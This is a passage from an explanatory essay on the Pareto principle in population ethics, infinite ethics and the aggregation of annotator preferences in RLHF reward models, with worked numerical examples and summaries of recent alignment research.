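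The second requirement implies that enough lives at 99 are better than the best lives. The third then implies that some number of lives at 98 is better than nothing, and the fourth implies that enough of them are better than the best lives. Repeating the last two steps gives the same result for lives at 97, 96 and eventually 1, which contradicts the first requirement. The same-number principle isn't one of the requirements, so giving it up wouldn't remove the contradiction.

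The fourth requirement seems the weakest. Someone could easily think that a world of lives at quality 30 is better than an empty one, and still deny that any number of such lives could match ten billion of the best. Kitcher objects that if lives are too poor ever to outweigh the best ones, adding them to an excellent world makes it worse, and that lives that make an excellent world worse can't make a good world by themselves. But someone who isn't already attracted to averaging may see no reason why adding lives worth living should make a world worse.

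He tentatively proposes measuring a life on two scales rather than by a single number, with indigestion and traffic jams on one and love and achievement on the other. No series of tiny steps on the second scale leads from a flourishing life to one barely worth living, so the chain from 99 to 1 breaks. He offers this as a formal solution and leaves open whether it fits our other judgements.

Another option is to leave worlds unranked relative to each other whenever their populations differ in size. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, attributes such a view to Ralf Bader and argues that a difference in numbers isn't enough to make worlds incomparable. It is easiest to understand why two options can't be compared when different values conflict, such as patriotism and care for one's mother, but a larger population of people with good lives seems only to contain more of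 the same value.

Lotteries also cause trouble for this option. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a modest extension of the Pareto principle, which applies to lotteries only if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both. Suppose Ana and Ben don't exist yet. In one lottery, a coin decides which of them will exist, with a life of quality 80. In the other, it decides whether both will exist, with lives of quality 60, or neither. Each has an even chance of existing under either lottery and would have a better life under the first, so by this principle the first is better. But the first always produces one life at 80, and on this view a world with one person is incomparable both with a world of two and with an empty one. The first lottery would then be better even though none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the second, which is hard to explain,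 though not contradictory.

### Fehige's principle for possible people

Neither the same-number principle nor the theorem uses preferences. In the essay collection *Preferences*, Fehige and Wessels (1998) describe the problem for a view that does use them. Some actions affect which preferences will exist, as well as whether they are satisfied, so we need to know how to count possible preferences.

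In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences. Suppose we give Ana a pill that makes her strongly wish for an even number of lamp posts in her street, and the number is already even. She gains a satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences", Fehige writes, in a passage quoted on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* page.

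This premise lets us include people who never exist. They have no preferences, and so no frustrated ones. Suppose Ana and Ben could have a daughter, Carla, who would have a thousand equally strong preferences, 999 of them satisfied. The table shows the number of frustrated preferences, so lower numbers are better.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla is never born | 3 | 3 | 0 |
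| Carla is born | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The state without Carla is Pareto-superior, because she has one frustrated preference if she is born and none if she isn't. If all thousand of her preferences were satisfied, the two states would be equally good. Creating a happy person therefore never improves the world for that person's sake, and nearly always makes it slightly worse. It can still be good for others. If Ana and Ben long for a child, each has a fourth frustrated preference in the state without Carla. The Pareto rule then doesn't rank the two states, but having Carla is better by the total number of frustrated preferences, which is 7 with her and 8 without.

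The premise has the advantage of explaining why many people see a strong reason not to create someone who will be miserable, but no similar reason to create someone who will be happy. It also removes Temkin's cycle, because every possible person now has a level in every state, and non-existence is at least as good as any other level. Not existing in F is better for Ben than living with frustrations in E, so E and F are unranked.

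The Pareto rule doesn't rank the two states in Clare's choice if each child would have some frustrated preferences, because the first child would have them only if Clare conceives now and the second only if she waits. To conclude that Clare should wait, we have to compare the frustrations of two different people, as Kitcher compares the quality of their lives.

The main objection to Fehige's premise is that it makes an empty world too good. If ten billion people had long, delightful lives but each once missed a train, everyone would have a frustrated preference, so a world in which nobody ever existed would be Pareto-superior. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses a drug that lets them live for a thousand years but prevents them from having children, so human history ends with them. He thinks this would probably be very much worse than if later generations existed. On Fehige's premise, the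 absence of those later people is no loss.

A defender can reply that this doesn't justify killing anybody, since living people want to keep living. Many of them also want humanity to continue, and that wish counts. But these replies make the value of a good future depend on whether somebody already wants it. Someone who thinks a delightful life makes the world better must reject the premise, and perhaps explain the pill differently, for example by saying that pointless wishes don't contribute to a good life. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists several published critiques and treats how to defend against them as an open research question.

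### Infinitely many people

If the same people exist in two worlds, the Pareto rule applies again, even if there are infinitely many of them. But in the infinite case, it conflicts with an idea of impartiality that is compatible with the rule when there are finitely many people. If we number the people by the integers, we can describe two worlds, w and v. In w, everybody above 0 has a utility of 1 and everybody else has 0. World v is the same, except that person 0 also has a utility of 1.

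| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| v | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The Pareto rule ranks v above w, because person 0 gains and nobody loses. But v gives each person the utility that the next person has in w. Under full impartiality, it doesn't matter who has which utility, so w and v must be equally good, which contradicts the Pareto ranking.

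With finitely many people, this can't happen, because rearranging their utilities leaves the total unchanged, while a Pareto improvement raises it. But the totals in w and v are both infinite. Goodman and Lederman (2024) explain in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that the conflict arises because an infinite set can be matched one to one with a proper subset of itself.

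Our own universe may contain infinitely many people. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, notes that measurements of the universe's curvature are consistent with its being infinite, in which case its population would probably be infinite too.

Full impartiality implies that helping person 0 makes the world no better. The same is true of much larger gains, because any two worlds in which infinitely many people have 1 and infinitely many have 0 are rearrangements of each other. Suppose only one person in a million has 1, and we raise almost everybody else to 1, leaving one in a million at 0. Infinitely many people gain and nobody loses, but full impartiality still implies that the world is no better. This seems a good reason to keep the Pareto rule and look for a weaker kind of impartiality.

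Economists often require only that a world remain equally good if finitely many people trade places. This condition is compatible with the Pareto rule, but it permits some odd rankings. Askell reports an example by Luc Lauwers of a rule that satisfies the condition even though it depends only on every second person in a sequence. Some complete rankings satisfy both this condition and the strong Pareto principle, but Lauwers and William Zame proved that nobody can explicitly describe one.

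### Askell's argument for incomparability

Askell keeps the Pareto principle and transitivity, and adds a different kind of impartiality. If we relabel the people in the same way in both worlds, the comparison between the worlds shouldn't change. The Pareto rule satisfies this condition because if person 0 gains before the relabelling, whoever takes person 0's place gains after it.

Goodman and Lederman give a short proof that these assumptions rule out a complete ranking. Suppose that in world x, even-numbered people have 1 and odd-numbered people have 0, and that in world y the values are reversed.

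1. Suppose x is better than y. Relabel the people by swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on in both directions. This turns x into y and y into x, so y must also be better than x, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, y can't be better than x.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Let x− be the same as x, except that person 0 has 0. By the Pareto principle x is better than x−, so y is better than x− too.
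3. Now leave person 0 alone and swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4, −1 with −2, and so on. This turns y into x− and x− into y. So x− must also be better than y, which is again impossible.

Neither world is better, and they aren't equally good, so they are incomparable. The argument that they aren't equally good resembles the small-improvement argument in the second section. In that section, comparing people's gains and losses could rank the states that the Pareto rule left unranked. These two worlds are incomparable even though we already know everyone's utility on a common scale.

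Askell extends the result to many other pairs in which infinitely many people do better in each world, including pairs with partly or entirely different populations. Other features of the worlds, such as where people live, cannot settle the ranking either, because relabelling leaves all such features unchanged.

One reply is to give up the Pareto principle and add up utility over larger and larger regions of space. Suppose infinitely many people live along a road, one per kilometre, each with a utility of 1. If they spread out to one every two kilometres and each has 1.5, the total in any long stretch falls by a quarter. The change counts as a loss under this method, although everybody is better off. Askell defends the Pareto principle against such views, and quotes one of its critics, Frank Arntzenius, who expects most people to find the principle's verdict better than his own theory's.

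A second reply keeps the Pareto principle and gives up the relabelling condition. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explores hyperreal numbers, which include different infinite sizes. If w has an infinite total, v can have that total plus 1, and so rank higher. But rearranging infinitely many people can then change a world's value. How x and y compare can depend on whether we start counting with an even or an odd person, which is hard to reconcile with impartiality. The theory would also need considerable work before it could handle a physically realistic universe.

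One can also accept some incomparability and try to limit it. Suppose five people have utility 1 in one world, one other person has utility 1 in a second world, and everyone else has 0 in each. The Pareto rule alone doesn't determine which world is better. Goodman and Lederman study a ranking that adds up each person's difference in utility between two worlds, whenever the order of adding doesn't affect the result. It ranks the first world higher. If utilities take only finitely many values in each world, this ranking compares the two worlds unless infinitely many people are better off in each than in the other. They prove that no ranking can compare more pairs if it satisfies the strong Pareto principle, the relabelling condition and a further condition that excludes giving extra weight to equality.

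How much this matters for real decisions depends on how far their effects reach. If an action affects only finitely many people, we can add up the gains and losses. But a choice that changes who is born could change every later generation, and if there are infinitely many of those, each outcome may contain infinitely many people who do better in it than in the other. Askell thinks that giving up any of her assumptions would be highly undesirable, but admits that accepting them raises serious puzzles about which actions are permissible. These puzzles affect both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories, and many of them arise even for someone who thinks an infinite universe very unlikely.

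## Combining people's preferences for AI systems

Developers of AI chatbots have to combine many people's preferences because they train one system on feedback from all of them. They also can't leave answers unranked, since the chatbot has to respond. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. A person, called an annotator, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many questions.
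2. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score, so that the scores match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

### From many choices to one score

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b is

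P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 0.69 gives two thirds. To fit the scores, developers assign each choice of a over b a loss of

ln(1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)])),

which is small when a scores well above b, and look for the scores with the lowest total loss.

Suppose there are only two answers, and 60% of choices favour answer a. The best fit then puts a ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead is the same whether every annotator picks a six times in ten, or 60% of annotators always pick a and the other 40% never pick it because they find it offensive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noise around a shared opinion.

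The third step can then magnify the majority's advantage. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving a rather than b by

e^(β[r(a) − r(b)]),

where β is larger when the penalty for changing is weaker. With a lead of 0.41 and β = 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give a about 98% of the time, although 40% of choices favoured b.

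Some developers lose information even earlier by taking a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores, so a 60–40 split counts the same as unanimity.

### The Pareto test for scores

Under the counterpart of the weak Pareto principle here, a should have a higher fitted score than b if every annotator prefers a to b. Halpern and colleagues don't expect unanimity to be common, but they think the test matters because a method that fails it doesn't reflect the strongest possible agreement.

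Scores pass the test if each answer can have any score and developers sample the comparisons evenly. At the best fit, the formula correctly predicts each answer's average success rate against the others, so answers with a higher average get a higher score. This gives the same order as the Borda count from the fourth section. If everybody prefers a to b, a always beats b, and anyone who prefers b to some third answer also prefers a to it, so a has the higher average.

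Even sampling is essential. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rank four answers as follows, from best to worst:

- Ana: c, a, b, d
- Ben: a, b, d, c
- Carla: d, c, a, b

All three prefer a to b. But suppose the developers ask them only about a and c, c and d, and d and b. By two to one, they choose c over a, d over c, and b over d. Each result gives the winner a lead of 0.69, so b scores 2.08 above a. Adding a direct comparison of a and b corrects the order only if the developers give it enough weight. If they instead ask everybody about all six pairs, a wins six of its nine comparisons, c wins five, d four and b three. The fitted scores then put a first and b last.

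Even if a score passes the test, the chatbot may still give the better answer, a, less often than the worse answer, b. If it gave b a thousand times as often as a before training, and training multiplies the odds of a over b by 58, it will still give b about 17 times as often as a.

### When scores depend on an answer's features

Developers also need scores for answers that nobody has compared. A reward model therefore calculates each score from the answer's features, which in practice are hundreds or thousands of numbers produced by a language model. In the simplest version, the score is linear, meaning the reward model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Changing one weight therefore affects the scores of many answers.

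Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that linear scores can fail the Pareto test even when the developers know every annotator's complete ranking and each of those rankings follows some linear score. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry fitting and nearly every other method that minimises a convex loss.

Their example has six answers, but four are enough. Suppose each answer has two features, its length in hundreds of words and a clarity rating. Ana and Ben rank answers by length plus ten times clarity, while Carla prefers shorter ones. Each person compares all six pairs of answers once.

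| Answer | Length | Clarity | Ana's and Ben's rank | Carla's rank | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.40 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.19 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.59 |
| d | 0.9 | 1.02 | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |

All three prefer d to c. Ana and Ben like it because it is slightly clearer, and Carla because it is slightly shorter. But the best linear fit is

0.213 × length + 0.380 × clarity,

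which puts c above d by about 0.014.

In the other five pairs, the longer answer wins by two to one, and the fit accounts for this partly by giving length a positive weight. Answer d loses more from that weight than it gains from its clarity. Ranking c and d in the wrong order adds little to the loss because the two answers are similar. If each answer could have its own score, d would rank well above c and tie with b.

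Ana's own formula is a linear score that passes the test. Fitting doesn't find such a score because it minimizes total loss, which is a different goal from agreeing with every unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that the failure occurs because the weights are limited in size, so fitting some comparisons well can mean getting others wrong. They show that it can happen even with one annotator if we limit the weights explicitly. Suppose she ranks answers by half their first feature plus their second. Answer a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1), so she puts a first, c second and b third. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06). These weights separate a widely from the other two, but they score c at −0.09 and b at 0, which reverses her ranking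 of b and c. With several annotators, no explicit limit is necessary. Their disagreements keep the weights small, since a large weight would make the loss from the outvoted choices too high.

### A rule based on majority contests

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising a score only when it contradicts a majority. The resulting scores agree with the majority on every pair whenever linear scores can. But the method sometimes fails the Pareto test, and they proved that the same is true of any linear method that uses only the direction of each majority. Such a method treats a unanimous preference the same as a narrow majority, so when it has to overrule some majority, it may overrule a unanimous one. Developers who take a majority vote before fitting linear scores have the same problem.

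Their solution starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Their method fills the ranking one place at a time, taking the remaining answer with the most majority wins, provided that some linear score can produce the ranking so far while respecting every unanimous preference. In the table, a beats three answers, b two, d one and c none. A linear score can produce the order a, b, d, c, so the rule adopts it.

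The rule always passes the Pareto test and follows the majority on every pair where a linear score can. It also ranks an answer first if most annotators do. It needs only the direction of each majority and a list of the unanimous pairs, which developers could estimate from samples, so no annotator has to give a complete ranking. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and don't claim that it trains better chatbots.

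### Bigger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the test can still fail with a more flexible reward model, one whose score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their construction needs only two features and three annotators, two of whom agree on everything. It uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one and a suitable limit on the size of the weights. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots.

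In each construction, the answers are chosen after the model's size is fixed, so no fixed size guarantees a pass. The constructions don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

Changing the data worked better. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. If the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different preferences, then linear fitting passes the test, even for pairs that nobody compared. If the fitted weights contradicted a preference that all annotators share, we could turn the weights, without making them larger, so that they moved closer to every annotator's own. Because the data is evenly spread, this would lower the loss for every annotator, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

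In the table, the arrow between a and c is about 22 times as long as the one between c and d. If we scale all six arrows to the same length and fit again, the order becomes b, a, d, c. This order matches the unanimous preference for d over c, even though the arrows are still far from evenly spread. But b has moved above a, although Ana and Ben prefer a.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majorities can lose in this way even with ideal data, but they doubt that this is a defect. If annotators fall into two groups, a rule that always follows the majority switches entirely from one group's view to the other's when the split moves from 51–49 to 49–51. A compromise may be better. Neither equal lengths nor evenly spread directions is always enough on its own to pass the Pareto test, so developers might have to collect new comparisons as well as rescale the old ones.

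In this work the "voters" can also be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which gives a ranking of the answers. Failing the test then means scoring one answer above another that is more helpful and less harmful. Hollender and Kraiczy find the test more realistic with principles as voters, because rankings by three principles agree far more often than rankings by thousands of people.

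Machine learning researchers often use "Pareto front" in a similar sense, for the set of models that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. A model's position on this front doesn't directly measure anyone's preferences. If the ratings miss something people care about, everybody might prefer a blunt answer to one that scores higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What it costs to enforce the test

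*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a separate correction to each answer's linear score. It looks for the smallest total correction such that whenever everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores at least η higher. It also requires the scores to follow majority preferences, except for some that it drops when those preferences form a cycle.

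Suitable corrections always exist, because with m answers we could ignore the features and space the scores η apart, symmetrically around zero. The sizes of the corrections then add up to η × m²/4, with m²/4 rounded down to a whole number. Nasipuri and colleagues show that in some cases any solution needs at least half that much.

The corrections apply only to particular answers, so they can't be used to score new ones. The researchers therefore developed a second method, which also penalises the linear part for preferences it gets wrong and keeps only the linear part at the end.

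They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. For each question, five people had ranked four statements. The results below are for samples of 500 questions, with 768 features for each statement.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
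| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Ordinary fitting reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, while the new method reversed about one in 227 and took a quarter of the computing time. The smallest corrections that satisfied all the required preferences totaled about 0.002, compared with 10 for the approach that ignores the features, so enforcing the test required little adjustment on these data. But the researchers counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used for fitting, so the figures don't measure how well the method ranks new statements.

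Better features can also expose disagreement that a reward model would otherwise miss. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. The formula then requires each winner's reward to exceed the loser's by 0.69, but the three differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If the features don't distinguish a from c, the reward model can't detect the cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features reduce the loss from confusing different answers but can increase the loss from cycles like this one. In experiments that included ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

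### What the test leaves undecided

Methods that pass the Pareto test can still produce very different rankings. The four answers in the table have 24 possible orders, and the 12 that put d above c all pass. They include a, b, d, c, which Ana and Ben want, and d, c, b, a, which Carla wants. With more annotators, fewer pairs have unanimous support, so even more orders pass.

The comparisons also don't show how much each person cares. Ana and Ben may barely notice the difference between a and d, while Carla may find long answers useless. Their total utility could then be highest with d, even though a wins every majority vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that two groups can make the same choices equally often even though a different answer would give each group its highest total utility.

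If each annotator makes only one comparison, an indifferent group can look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. This matters to anyone who wants to avoid an answer that half the users hate. Recent work shows that two comparisons per person are enough to tell the two groups apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences relate to features.

Developers can also do without a single ranking. One approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that, on average, wins at least half of its comparisons with any other mix. For the three rankings listed earlier, where a beats d, d beats c and c beats a, it gives a, c and d a third of the time each. It never gives b, which everybody likes less than a, but Ana still gets her least favourite answer, d, a third of the time. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, no method that uses only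 anonymous comparisons can guarantee a larger share of the best possible total utility than this one, apart from minor terms.

A chatbot could instead learn what each user likes, and give Carla short answers and Ana long ones. This works well when an answer affects only the people involved, as with the desk swap. It works less well when somebody wants help with a misleading political advert, because the advert also affects other people. Personalised answers could also reinforce what users already believe.

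### Annotators and the people affected

An annotator who picks the better of two answers is comparing the answers, not the social states that would result from them. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to get a tenant to leave, and every annotator picks the more thorough answer. They have judged which answer serves the landlord better, but if asked which state they would rather live in, they might choose the one where the tenant keeps the flat. The tenant's own preference doesn't count unless she is an annotator. So even if the scores favor the answer that every annotator picked, the resulting state may not be Pareto-superior.

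Annotators also judge a small sample of answers without seeing what happens when people act on them. A chatbot that millions of people use may change what those people want, which raises the same difficulty as Paul's choice between art school and business school.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The landlord's chatbot may have good direct alignment but poor social alignment. Korinek and Balwit accept that social preferences only partially order the available choices, but think an AI system should follow this ordering where it exists. For example, they expect broad agreement that AI systems should avoid loss of life and harmful discrimination.

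This proposal resembles the Pareto rule but requires less agreement, since a broad consensus can outweigh the objection of someone who profits from discrimination. It therefore applies to many more cases, but someone has to decide how broad the consensus must be and whose objections it may override.

The AI system also needs guidance where society has no shared ranking. Refusing to act isn't neutral, because it leaves the existing state in place. According to aashishreddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Korinek and Balwit suggest that the system should respect fundamental rights in such cases. The essay contrasts this with a 2023 paper by Abhilash Mishra, who uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue that no democratic method can align one AI system with everybody. Mishra would prefer that developers build smaller systems for groups of similar users.

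Sen's paradox does affect the suggestion about rights. If the system follows Prude and Lewd where they agree and uses their rights to rank the other pairs, it produces the cycle described in the sixth section. The system can avoid this by treating rights as limits on what it may do, as Nozick proposed for people, instead of using them to fill gaps in the ranking. Smaller systems for similar users wouldn't remove the conflict, because what one group does with its system can harm another.

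### When the owners have different beliefs

Most of these methods treat the system's users as if they held the same beliefs about the world. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2017 what happens if they don't. Suppose Ana and Ben jointly own an AI system and want a policy to which no other is Pareto-superior by their own expectations. If the policy can include random choices, it must maximise a weighted sum

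w_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × E_B[u_B],

where E_A is an expectation according to Ana's beliefs and E_B one according to Ben's. Critch showed that as the system observes the world, it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability which that person gave to what it has observed. It therefore gives more and more weight to whoever predicts better.

In Ana and Ben's dispute about the office walls, Ana wants green and expects rain with probability 0.8, while Ben wants blue and expects rain with probability 0.2. Suppose each has a utility of 1 for getting their colour and 0 otherwise, and their weights start out equal. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes four times Ben's and the system paints the walls green; if it stays dry, it paints them blue. In advance, each expects a utility of 0.8 from this policy. A system that kept their weights equal and tossed a coin would give each an expected utility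 of only 0.5.

If Ana and Ben each repeat their forecast independently for ten days and it rains every day, Ana's weight becomes about a million times Ben's. The system then gives almost no weight to what Ben wants, although being wrong about the weather doesn't make his wishes matter less.

One defence of this result is that Ben agreed to the policy and would have gained as much from ten dry days. Such a policy might also be the only kind that two suspicious owners would accept, since each expects it to favour their side. But their agreement is another case of spurious unanimity, because each accepts the policy only because they believe the other is wrong. A designer who thinks such agreement doesn't count in the policy's favour has no reason to let the system's priorities change over time. She could keep the weights fixed and let the system form its own estimate from the evidence, though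 both owners might then prefer a different system.

### Agreed norms instead of combined preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that an AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean to them, and that some values may be impossible to weigh on a single scale. The theory of rational choice also provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. In their view, an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms.

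A chatbot that tutors children shows the appeal of this view. A pupil stuck on her homework may prefer the full solution to a hint, and annotators who imagine themselves in her place may agree. A good tutor would often give the hint anyway. The norms of tutoring explain why, without anyone having to compare the pupil's preference with those of her parents and teachers.

Defenders of a preference-based approach can reply that preferences needn't be momentary wishes. The pupil may want the solution now and still prefer, on reflection, a state in which she learns algebra. People comparing complete social states can also consider honesty, fairness and a tutor's duties. And if everyone affected prefers one set of norms to another, it would be odd to adopt the less preferred set. The Pareto principle can therefore still be used to check norms, even if nobody uses it to score individual answers.

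The defender can add that negotiation doesn't avoid the need to combine preferences, because parents may disagree about how strict a tutor should be, and somebody has to decide. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that developers train on a written constitution. The constitution itself results from combining people's preferences about principles, and somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

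Unlike a formula, agreement can still lead people to accept a norm as fair even though it isn't their favourite, much as Kitcher's citizens settle on a list that each of them can live with. But negotiations can stall if everybody has to agree, as with the vetoes in the third section. A proposal for agreed norms therefore also needs a rule for what the AI system should do until people agree.
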